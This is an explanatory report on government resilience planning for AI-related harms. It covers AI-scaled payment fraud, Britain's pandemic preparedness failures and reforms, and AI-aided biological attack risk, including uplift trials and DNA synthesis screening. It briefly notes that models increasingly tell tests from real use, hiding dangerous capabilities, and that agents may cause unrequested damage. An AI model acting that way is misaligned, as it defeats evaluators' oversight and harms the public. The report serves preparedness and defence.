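# Whole-of-Government Plans for Resilience Against Harms from Advanced AI

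## What a national resilience plan for AI is

A national resilience plan for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out in advance what a government will do if AI contributes to serious harm: which ministry takes charge, which agencies help, what the law allows them to do, and what staff and equipment they will need. Governments have long had such plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks, but planning for AI is newer. Most of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Planners have in mind emergencies such as a biological attack that a model helped someone prepare, a wave of computer break-ins through software flaws that models found, and damage that nobody asked for, caused by an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with tools and little human supervision).

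"Resilience" has a fairly settled meaning here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, defines it as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. The four verbs describe successive stages of an event. For example, a company resists a cyberattack by making staff confirm each login on a second device, and absorbs it by cutting off the infected part of the network so that the rest keeps running. It recovers by restoring files from offline backups, and adapts by reporting the attack to a body that passes on the lesson.

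Most of these measures were developed for earlier emergencies that did not involve AI, so for most of them there is little concrete evidence of how well they work when AI is involved. Bengio and colleagues call current AI resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. Funding is also small compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, offered research grants of up to £200,000 each, £4 million in all, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund of $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but the pledge also covers other causes, so it is unclear how much will go to resilience.

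### Why governments plan for harm that gets past the developer

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. If these safeguards worked reliably, a government would have much less to prepare for. Bengio and colleagues found that developers have made models harder to trick but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release.

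Developers also lose control of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor this or recall the copies. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Planners can treat that gap as a rough measure of warning time, because a capability that one company controls today will probably be outside anyone's control within about a year.

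Falling costs also make AI development harder to supervise. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 model took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government can supervise a handful of large companies, but supervising every small group that can afford to train a capable model would be impractical, and Bernardi and colleagues think it would also be undesirable.

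AI can also cause harm when no safeguard has failed. If power grid operators rely on an AI system's advice and stop checking it, one wrong answer can cause a blackout even if every answer looks innocuous. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists this kind of overreliance among the four priorities of its societal resilience team, alongside fraud and crime, emotional dependence on chatbots, and instability in financial markets where AI agents trade. A developer can hardly test for these harms in a laboratory, because they depend on who uses the system and what they connect it to. Developers bear only part of the burden of these harms, and one objection to public resilience plans is that they leave even more of it with the public.

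### From a capability to its harm

Bernardi and colleagues sort possible measures by where they act on the path from an AI capability to damage in the world. The path has five steps: development, diffusion (people get access to the capability), use, initial harm, and impact. Measures at the first two steps change the AI itself or who can get it. They call measures at the later steps adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. An adaptation measure can *avoid* the harmful use, *defend* against the initial harm once someone attempts it, or *remedy* the damage once the harm has happened. They compare this with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

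Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares adapting to AI with adapting to cars. Thanks to seatbelts, airbags, enforced speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. But those changes took decades, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond.

A fraud against a US hospital group shows how the steps fit together. In June 2023 a hacker broke into the email account of a supplier to Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, posed as the supplier and asked the group to send future payments to a different bank account. The thieves got $5.3 million, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Former CPA Sentenced for Laundering Stolen Children’s Healthcare of Atlanta Funds*. There is no sign that the hacker used AI, but a language model would let a criminal try the same trick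 on a thousand hospitals at once, with a different and fluent letter to each. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that the immediate danger comes more from this gain in scale and credibility than from AI that breaks into systems by itself, and that organisations once too small to be worth a criminal's time can now become targets.

The table follows an invented AI-written version of the Atlanta fraud through the five steps.

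| Step | What happens | What could stop it or soften it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing business email | Training the model to refuse requests for fraud | Developer |
| Diffusion | Criminals rent or download the model | Releasing it in stages; barring abusive customers | Developer, hosting company |
| Use | A criminal has the model write a supplier's request for new bank details | *Avoid:* keeping staff and supplier contacts off public pages; prosecuting fraudsters and money launderers | Hospital, police |
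| Initial harm | A clerk changes the account number and the next payment goes to the criminal | *Defend:* phoning the supplier on a number already on file; requiring a second person's approval | Hospital |
| Impact | The supplier goes unpaid, deliveries stop and patients wait | *Remedy:* freezing the transfer; insurance; emergency credit | Bank, insurer, health ministry |

The phone call is probably the strongest measure in the table, and it works just as well against a letter that a person wrote. Like much adaptation, it does not require the defender to know whether AI was involved.

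It is harder to say how much AI adds to this crime today. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. Business email compromise, the term for frauds like the one in Atlanta, cost $3 billion that year, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). But $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Even if the remaining $261 million or so were all from business email compromise, it would be less than a tenth of that crime's losses. The FBI thinks its count may be too low, which seems likely, since victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote an email. On the confirmed figures, though,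 AI-written messages account for only a small part of payment fraud so far.

### The parts of an emergency plan

If one hospital receives a fraudulent letter asking it to change a supplier's bank account number, it can phone the supplier itself. But if criminals used AI to send tailored letters to every hospital in a country in the same week, and a third of the hospitals changed the number, suppliers across the country would go unpaid and the government would need its emergency plan. These plans differ in detail between countries but have much the same parts.

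The first is a risk assessment, in which officials estimate how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. Many governments keep the results in a risk register, a ranked list of serious risks. They usually separate acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which are slow pressures that ordinary policy handles. Low-level, ongoing hospital fraud is chronic, but the week of letters is acute, and a government that has classified AI fraud only as a chronic risk may have no emergency plan for it. In the United States, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) explains, officials also use the national assessment to identify the capabilities the country would need to manage the event, which they can then buy or train for.

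A plan also needs a lead department, the ministry responsible for planning for a given risk and for the response to it. In the hospital case, the health ministry could claim the lead because the victims are hospitals, the interior ministry because this is a crime, the finance ministry because the money is moving through banks, and the digital ministry because AI is involved. The government has to choose one before the crisis begins. A coordinating centre then brings the departments together, keeps a shared account of events and settles disputes between them. It supports the lead department without replacing it.

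The lead department needs what planners call response capabilities, meaning things it is able to do in an emergency. Here they would include warning every hospital within hours, getting banks to freeze suspect transfers, tracing the senders and lending hospitals enough to pay their suppliers. Each requires staff, equipment or contracts that are already in place. Many also require legal powers, for instance to freeze hundreds of accounts without a separate court order for each, or to make an AI company hand over a customer's records. Powers that a parliament has not yet granted are of little use in an emergency that lasts a week. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of measuring such capabilities and argues that states must know well in advance who will act and with what authority and resources.

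Exercises come next. They rehearse the emergency, around a table or in the field, to find gaps such as an out-of-date contact list or two agencies that each assumed the other would call the banks. The last step is a review after an exercise, a real incident or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), and it should lead to changes in the plan. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar loop for society as a whole, in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure its effect. They use "resilience" slightly more narrowly, to mean the capacity to keep that loop running.

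A country can have every part of a resilience plan on paper without those parts working well. The American system covers prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery, but in 2023 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs much of it, found significant gaps. *AI Emergency Preparedness* lists gaps in planning, organisation, equipment, training, exercises, capacity and coordination. These are gaps in basic preparedness for emergencies in general, before AI is considered.

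### What "whole-of-government" adds and what it costs

A whole-of-government plan assigns tasks across many departments and agencies under one coordinating body. The argument for it is that a single harm can involve the responsibilities of several ministries. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An aviation plan alone could not have fixed that. Similarly, in the hospital case, the health ministry knows which suppliers matter most to patients but cannot stop a bank transfer.

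The drawback is that a shared task can end up with no one responsible for it. If six agencies help warn hospitals and the warning goes out two days late, each can truthfully say it did its part. Coordination also takes time, since any agency that must agree can cause a delay. Resilience is also easy to underfund, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because its benefits are spread so widely that no single body has much reason to pay for it.

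Setting up coordination also seems easier than being ready to respond to an incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written for the World Internet Conference by a group from Chinese institutions, rated 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for coordinating agencies and regulating AI. About 40% had them for responding to an AI incident, restoring systems and learning from it afterwards, and only around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The 40% figure may overstate readiness, because a country can earn the top grade for incident response without ever having held an exercise, provided it has a plan, has handled a real AI incident of any size, and meets a few other conditions on coordination and review.

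Anyone judging a national plan can ask four questions. The first is who leads it. One named office that can give instructions to the others is better than a committee. The second is what capabilities and powers the government has now, since a strategy paper may list many that it only hopes to acquire. The third is whether anyone has tested the plan, in an exercise or a real emergency, and whether the plan changed as a result. The fourth is what evidence shows that the plan works. An exercise is not enough, because it mostly shows that people can carry out their instructions. For example, hospital clerks can rehearse calling a supplier to confirm a payment until all of them get it right, but the hospital will still lose the money if a thief changed the supplier's number on file a month earlier.

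## How Britain's pandemic plans failed and were rebuilt

Before Covid-19, Britain had nearly every part of a pandemic preparedness plan. Officials had ranked the risk, one ministry had the lead, a national strategy was in force, and ministers had rehearsed it. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the coronavirus that arrived, though in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had believed it was among the best prepared in the world. The report is the first from the public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge. The inquiry could compel people to hand over documents and testify. It drew on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses, so the report gives an unusually detailed account of how a plan can look complete and still fail.

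### One disease on the register

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, pandemic influenza was the most serious civil emergency in the government's risk assessments. In 2018 officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of happening in any year, since there had been three in the 20th century, and that it could kill 750,000 people in a "reasonable worst case". A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible version of an event, which planners use to represent a group of similar risks.

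For infectious disease the planners had only two such scenarios.

| | Pandemic influenza | New disease other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths assumed in 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties assumed in 2019 | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of countermeasures | None assumed, because it was hard to predict | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |
| Matching preparations | A national strategy, stockpiles, plans for handling mass deaths | Specialist units for small numbers of patients |

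By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. No scenario in its pandemic planning had covered a new disease other than influenza on that scale.

Officials had modelled the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, with only one confirmed case in Britain. Their expert advisers had said an outbreak like SARS was likely, but they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The health department used SARS as its only model anyway, so anyone relying on the assessment could reasonably conclude that a disease other than flu would stay small.

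The flu scenario had a different weakness. It made no allowance for countermeasures, and planners came to treat the outcome of an unslowed virus as unavoidable. The 2011 national strategy assumed that Britain almost certainly could not contain a new flu virus. It also assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die, or up to 837,500 people in 2020. It set local services the aim of coping with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a document that predated him, and he had left it unchanged for 18 months, but his point seems right. A severe flu pandemic would also have called for ways to slow the virus, and Britain had planned hardly any.

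Because neither scenario called for mass testing, nobody built the capacity for it. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for outbreaks, expected to test and trace a few hundred people in what it called a "large scale" outbreak of a dangerous new disease. The new treatment centres for such airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 referred repeatedly to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government could not produce it when the inquiry asked, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

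The strategy failed against Covid-19 even though the disease, like influenza, spreads mainly through the air. It would have been less suited to diseases that spread in other ways. People catch cholera from water and food, Zika from mosquitoes, Ebola by touch, and HIV through sex or blood. A plan built around airborne spread and a flu vaccine has little to offer against HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people worldwide.

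In early 2020 ministers abandoned the strategy and improvised. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that lockdown was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines on when to use it or what it should achieve. The Treasury had no plan for supporting a population that had to stay at home, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, doubted that any Western finance ministry had one.

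Hallett found that SARS and the related disease MERS had already made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She rejected some government witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that wrote the risk assessments, argued that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken staff the unit did not have. Hallett also accepted expert evidence that no one could reasonably expect full readiness for an unknown disease on this scale. But much better preparation was possible. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories, and in January 2020 it was able to find and isolate Covid-19 cases quickly.

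### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

British officials had an opportunity to learn from South Korea four years before Covid-19. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, whose scenario began with three MERS patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had managed its own outbreak, in which it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of enforced quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not the briefing paper or the quarantine planning. The association representing local councils did not learn of the exercise until autumn 2022.

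Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. It lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from the health service, 13 government departments, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, local emergency planners and six prisons. The imagined flu pandemic affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. According to the UK Government's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, the scenario was set in the seventh week of the response, with a vaccine on order but not yet available. Participants could therefore practise coping with the peak, but not stopping the disease at the start.

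Even so, the exercise's organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and they listed 22 lessons. Hallett found that 14 of these were still incomplete across the UK in June 2020.

The delay began soon after the exercise. In February 2017 a committee of senior ministers agreed that officials should study more radical ways to limit transmission, look at different kinds of pandemic, and consider keeping non-essential workers at home. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan that left out all three. The ministerial committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The board's existence had reassured Hancock because it suggested that someone was handling the problem.

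Ministers defended the diversion of staff, pointing out that the EU preparations had brought in about 15,000 extra staff, who could later work on the pandemic, and had improved medicine stockpiles and knowledge of supply chains. The readiness board had also finished a draft emergency bill and some work on handling excess deaths. But the board was already behind schedule before the EU work interrupted it, so the diversion explains only part of the failure. Emergency planners face such pressure constantly. One official counted at least 32 events since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to shift effort from one emergency to another.

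### The dispute over who should lead

The health department had the lead for pandemics under Britain's "lead government department" model. Hallett thinks this model is fundamentally unsuited to emergencies that involve the whole state. For example, health officials need the Home Office to provide screening facilities at the border and the Treasury to pay for income support for people in isolation. Either department may have reasonable objections, and a health secretary has no authority to overrule them. When Covid-19 came, the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government on the prime minister's behalf, took charge anyway, so the people who ran the response had not led the preparations. Hallett recommended abolishing the model for emergencies of this kind and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them.

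The UK Government (2025) agreed that the centre needed a stronger role but kept the lead department model. The Cabinet Office now leads jointly with the relevant department on each risk that could affect the whole state. It has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when it takes over the response. The government argues that departments that work with a sector every day have the contacts, expertise and tools to respond, and that duplicating these at the centre would cause confusion. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, other departments would deal with the effects on hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate.

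This argument is fair for power cuts, where it is obvious which department knows the most, but weaker for threats that do not clearly belong to any department. A February 2022 government review cited by Hallett found that the lead department approach "can stall" in new kinds of crisis, because departments are sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and the Cabinet Office is sometimes reluctant to give it up. Joint leadership could make that worse unless the thresholds are clear, which outsiders cannot check because the plans are internal.

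The table compares the main recommendations with the government's position in July 2025.

| Hallett's recommendation | The government's position |
|---|---|
| One ministerial committee on resilience, under the leader or deputy leader of the government | Set up the committee, under a senior Cabinet Office minister |
| Abolish the lead department model for whole-state emergencies | Refused; the Cabinet Office leads jointly |
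| Assess a range of scenarios for each risk | Promised a review of its methods and began a pilot |
| One UK-wide strategy for whole-state emergencies | Refused as unwieldy; points to its Resilience Action Plan and the internal plans |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Scheduled one for autumn 2025, and a large national exercise each year from 2026 to 2030 |
| Publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six | Will publish findings, but may take up to 12 months |
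| Create an independent statutory body to advise on readiness and assess it | Agreed that its planning needs more independent scrutiny |

The slower timetable for reports matters because, under Hallett's deadlines, outsiders would have had the findings of Cygnus by early 2017 and a list of named tasks by that spring, and could have asked why nobody was doing them.

### Exercise Pegasus and the new strategy

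In 2022 the government also split the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit into a Resilience Directorate and a separate unit for COBR, the government's crisis centre. Hallett saw little substantive difference from the old arrangement. The government has since merged the two into a COBR Directorate, so the same organisation again handles both preparation and response. That removes one handover in a crisis, but more reorganisation risks losing people who remember the last emergency.

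Exercise Pegasus, which health minister Ashley Dalton announced in September 2025, was a better test of the new system. Dalton (2025) told Parliament that a pandemic was still the top risk on the national register. Thousands of people took part in Pegasus, a Tier 1 exercise, which NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* defines as a national exercise in which ministers take part and COBR meets. It involved every government department, the devolved governments, public agencies and local emergency planners, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, which calls it the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

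Its designers avoided some of Cygnus's mistakes. Parallel Parliament (2025) records that they invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Participants worked through the virus's emergence on 18 September, attempts to contain it on 9 October, and efforts to limit the damage on 30 October. This time they had to decide what to do while containment was still possible. The disease was neither influenza nor a coronavirus, so they could not simply repeat the response to Covid-19. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026.

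It is harder to tell how well the participants did. The government used early findings from Pegasus to write its new pandemic strategy, but scheduled the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the third exercise day. That is later than the three months Hallett recommended, and would also miss the government's own 12-month limit unless the months are counted from the recovery phase. There is good evidence that the government rehearsed a better scenario in Pegasus, but until the report is out, only weak evidence that it can handle one.

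The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026 and backed by about £1 billion, replaced the flu strategy of 2011. The measures listed by the National Health Executive directly address the gaps of 2020: mass testing and contact tracing, larger stockpiles of laboratory chemicals and equipment, and a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" that would give ministers legal options for different pathogens. But the government says the strategy is for rebuilding readiness by 2030 and is not a plan for responding to a pandemic.

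The response plan is separate, and the government now intends to organise it by route of transmission instead of planning for a single disease. There are five main routes: the air, touch, food and water, insects and similar carriers, and sex or blood. This makes sense because the route largely determines which measures will help. Masks and ventilation work against an airborne virus even if it is new, but not against one that mosquitoes carry. In July 2025 the UK Government expected to finish the plan for respiratory diseases that summer and then adapt it to the other routes. Starting with the air is reasonable, since flu and coronaviruses both spread that way. The danger is that work on the other four will stop when staff are moved to the next emergency, as happened after Cygnus.

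### Why nobody knew how ready Britain was

Before 2020 the government had no independent measure of readiness. Hallett found that local emergency planners assessed themselves against voluntary standards, and that the Cabinet Office did not know how prepared other departments were. The Cabinet Office had stopped its survey of local capabilities after 2017 without a clear replacement.

International rankings were falsely reassuring about how well prepared Britain was. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both went on to have many more Covid-19 deaths per person than South Korea, which had ranked ninth.

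In 2020, Najmul Haider and colleagues reported in *Epidemiology & Infection* that the scores did not correlate with how fast countries detected Covid-19 or with how many people died. In 2022, researchers who studied 177 countries over the first 21 months of the pandemic reported in *The Lancet* that preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection or fatality rates. They found that countries where people trusted the government and each other tended to have fewer infections.

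Defenders of the index reply that such comparisons are unfair to well-prepared countries. These countries tend to be rich, so their people are older and more likely to die of Covid-19, and they record more of their deaths. In *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for this by using estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), adjusted for age and national income. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. However, some of these researchers had helped create the index, and the result did not hold when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

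The index may well capture real differences between strong and weak health systems, but it was a poor predictor of which top-ranked countries would do best. It scored countries on their laboratories, plans and trained staff, which help only if leaders use them in time and for the right purpose. In Britain's case, Hallett remarks, the preparation was for carrying out the 2011 strategy.

### What carries over to other threats

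Much of what went wrong could also happen in planning for other new threats. Planners can focus on one vivid scenario and buy only the equipment it requires. For example, an AI emergency plan that considered only cyberattacks by criminals might leave the government unable to deal with an AI agent causing damage without anyone directing it. Actions identified in a cyber exercise are also as easy to forget as those from Exercise Alice if nobody is assigned to carry them out. In 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government to set priorities by impact and existing capabilities more than by likelihood. Planners in other fields could do the same. This advice probably matters more for AI than for pandemics, because officials could base their 3% estimate on three pandemics in a century, while there is no comparable record of AI emergencies.

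Other lessons depend on how diseases behave. Contact tracing and quarantine work because an infection passes from person to person over days, which leaves time to find and isolate the next people in the chain. Anyone can copy a harmful program around the world in minutes, and there may be no chain to follow. Publishing the weaknesses found in a pandemic exercise also carries little risk, whereas publishing those found in a cyber exercise could show attackers where to strike. Hallett's recommendation allows an exception for national security, and planners for cyber or AI emergencies would need to use it more often. They would then need another way to make sure that departments fix the weaknesses, such as an independent inspector with access to secret reports.

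## Preparing for a biological attack aided by AI

Existing plans come closer to covering a deliberate outbreak than any other emergency that AI might contribute to. Hospitals would treat the sick, laboratories would look for the cause and companies would try to make a vaccine, much as in a natural epidemic. The police would also have to find the attacker, who might strike again. If hospitals in three distant cities admitted patients with the same unfamiliar lung infection in one week, and investigators later learned that the attacker had used an AI model for help with laboratory work, responsibility would pass between agencies at almost every step.

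| Step | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the screening systems; the health department lists approved suppliers | Science and technology department |
| Detecting the outbreak | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) |
| Finding the source | FBI | Police, with the Ministry of Defence leading on laboratory forensics |
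| Tests, vaccines and drugs | Health department | Health department and UKHSA |
| Decontaminating buildings | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Environment department |
| Coordinating the response | Department of Homeland Security, mainly through FEMA | Cabinet Office |

Most of the British assignments come from the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a July 2026 progress report on a 2023 strategy. The report divides the work into 15 outcomes and names a lead for each. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) also includes biological risks in the COBR Directorate's remit.

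### How much AI helps with laboratory biology

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models would help. Two trials released in February 2026 measured directly how much AI models help, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

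The computer trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), compared novices who could use large language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so it is higher than the ratio of those percentages. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. As a rough comparison, expert virologists averaged about 22% when the test's developers gave it to them in 2025. But the models made no clear difference on a benchmark of long-form virology tasks, where novices scored 0.58 without them and 0.53 with them.

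The laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), lasted eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask an expert. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

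About 5% of the group with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

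Researchers disagree about what results like these mean for real attacks, and their views depend largely on what they think stops attackers now. The second trial, done in a laboratory, is reassuring if the main barrier is practical skill, because the models helped far less with laboratory work than with tasks on a screen. The first trial matters more if the barrier is knowledge. The laboratory trial could also easily have missed a real effect, because only about nine people finished the core tasks.

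The laboratory trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in two months, but poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. It also doesn't show how much AI helps a trained biologist who lacks one skill, which is probably the more worrying case.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

Most laboratories that need synthetic DNA order it from specialist companies, which gives governments a physical product to control. Before shipping an order, a company that screens verifies who the customer is and uses software to compare the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software flags an order, staff ask what it is for, and they refuse or report it if they are not satisfied with the answer. Screening works the same way whether or not the customer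 had help from AI, although AI-designed sequences exposed a gap in the software, which its developers have since repaired.

In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first government guidance to 2010. In April 2024 the White House made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding in the life sciences. An executive order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and comes into full force in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

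Under the new, stricter policy, anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Companies used to declare their own compliance, but NIST will now write the standards, verify the screening systems and try to get test orders past them. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department, working with the agriculture department, will keep the public list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

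The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong reason to check what their staff buy.

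The policy's main weakness is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip it. NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive in time, according to a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). A later president could also rewrite the policy, since it is not a law.

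Congress could fix most of this, and support for doing so is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of the major AI companies, biologists, security experts and critics of AI together asked lawmakers to make screening mandatory. Large American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Members of both parties have introduced bills in the House and the Senate, but neither has become law.

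Britain is further from making screening mandatory. Its screening guidance is voluntary, and the UK government spent the past year surveying how many companies and users follow it. The government intends to decide by mid-2027 whether to make the guidance legally binding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters but less so for companies that sell only at home.

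Sentinel Bio, a funder of this work, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Meeting both targets would give weaker protection than the percentages suggest, because an attacker would not choose a supplier at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want companies and governments to avoid disclosing which providers might let a bad order through.

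### Detecting the outbreak

If prevention fails, the next task is to detect the outbreak quickly. If the number of infections doubles every week, detecting the outbreak a week sooner would halve the number of people infected when the response begins. No hospital or vaccine factory could achieve this as cheaply.

In the three-city case, doctors would probably first test for common infections. Those tests would come back negative, and each hospital might see only a few puzzling patients. The UK government is trying to shorten this stage with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one suspected microbe. Eighteen National Health Service (NHS) sites have begun to set up the service for severe respiratory illness. The service takes seven hours on average to reach a diagnosis, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The government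 had promised to expand it to as many as 30 sites and now aims to do so by mid-2027.

Eight large hospital sites also send sequencing data to a national platform, which could link cases in different cities. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the platform identified a suspected disease-causing microbe in over 90% of about 900 samples. Most of those patients presumably had familiar infections, so this result is weak evidence of how reliably the platform would identify a new one. The seven hours also exclude the time before a patient becomes ill enough to reach a participating hospital.

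Wastewater can show signs of an outbreak earlier, because infected people shed some pathogens into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor. UKHSA has monitored wastewater for polio since 2014 and also used the method during the Covid-19 pandemic. It now samples 31 sites, with targeted tests for 12 priority pathogens. Because these tests detect only the pathogens they are designed for, recognising an unfamiliar agent would also require metagenomic sequencing of the wastewater. Over the next year, the government plans to extend sampling to more municipal, transport and hospital sites and to start sampling the air in crowded places.

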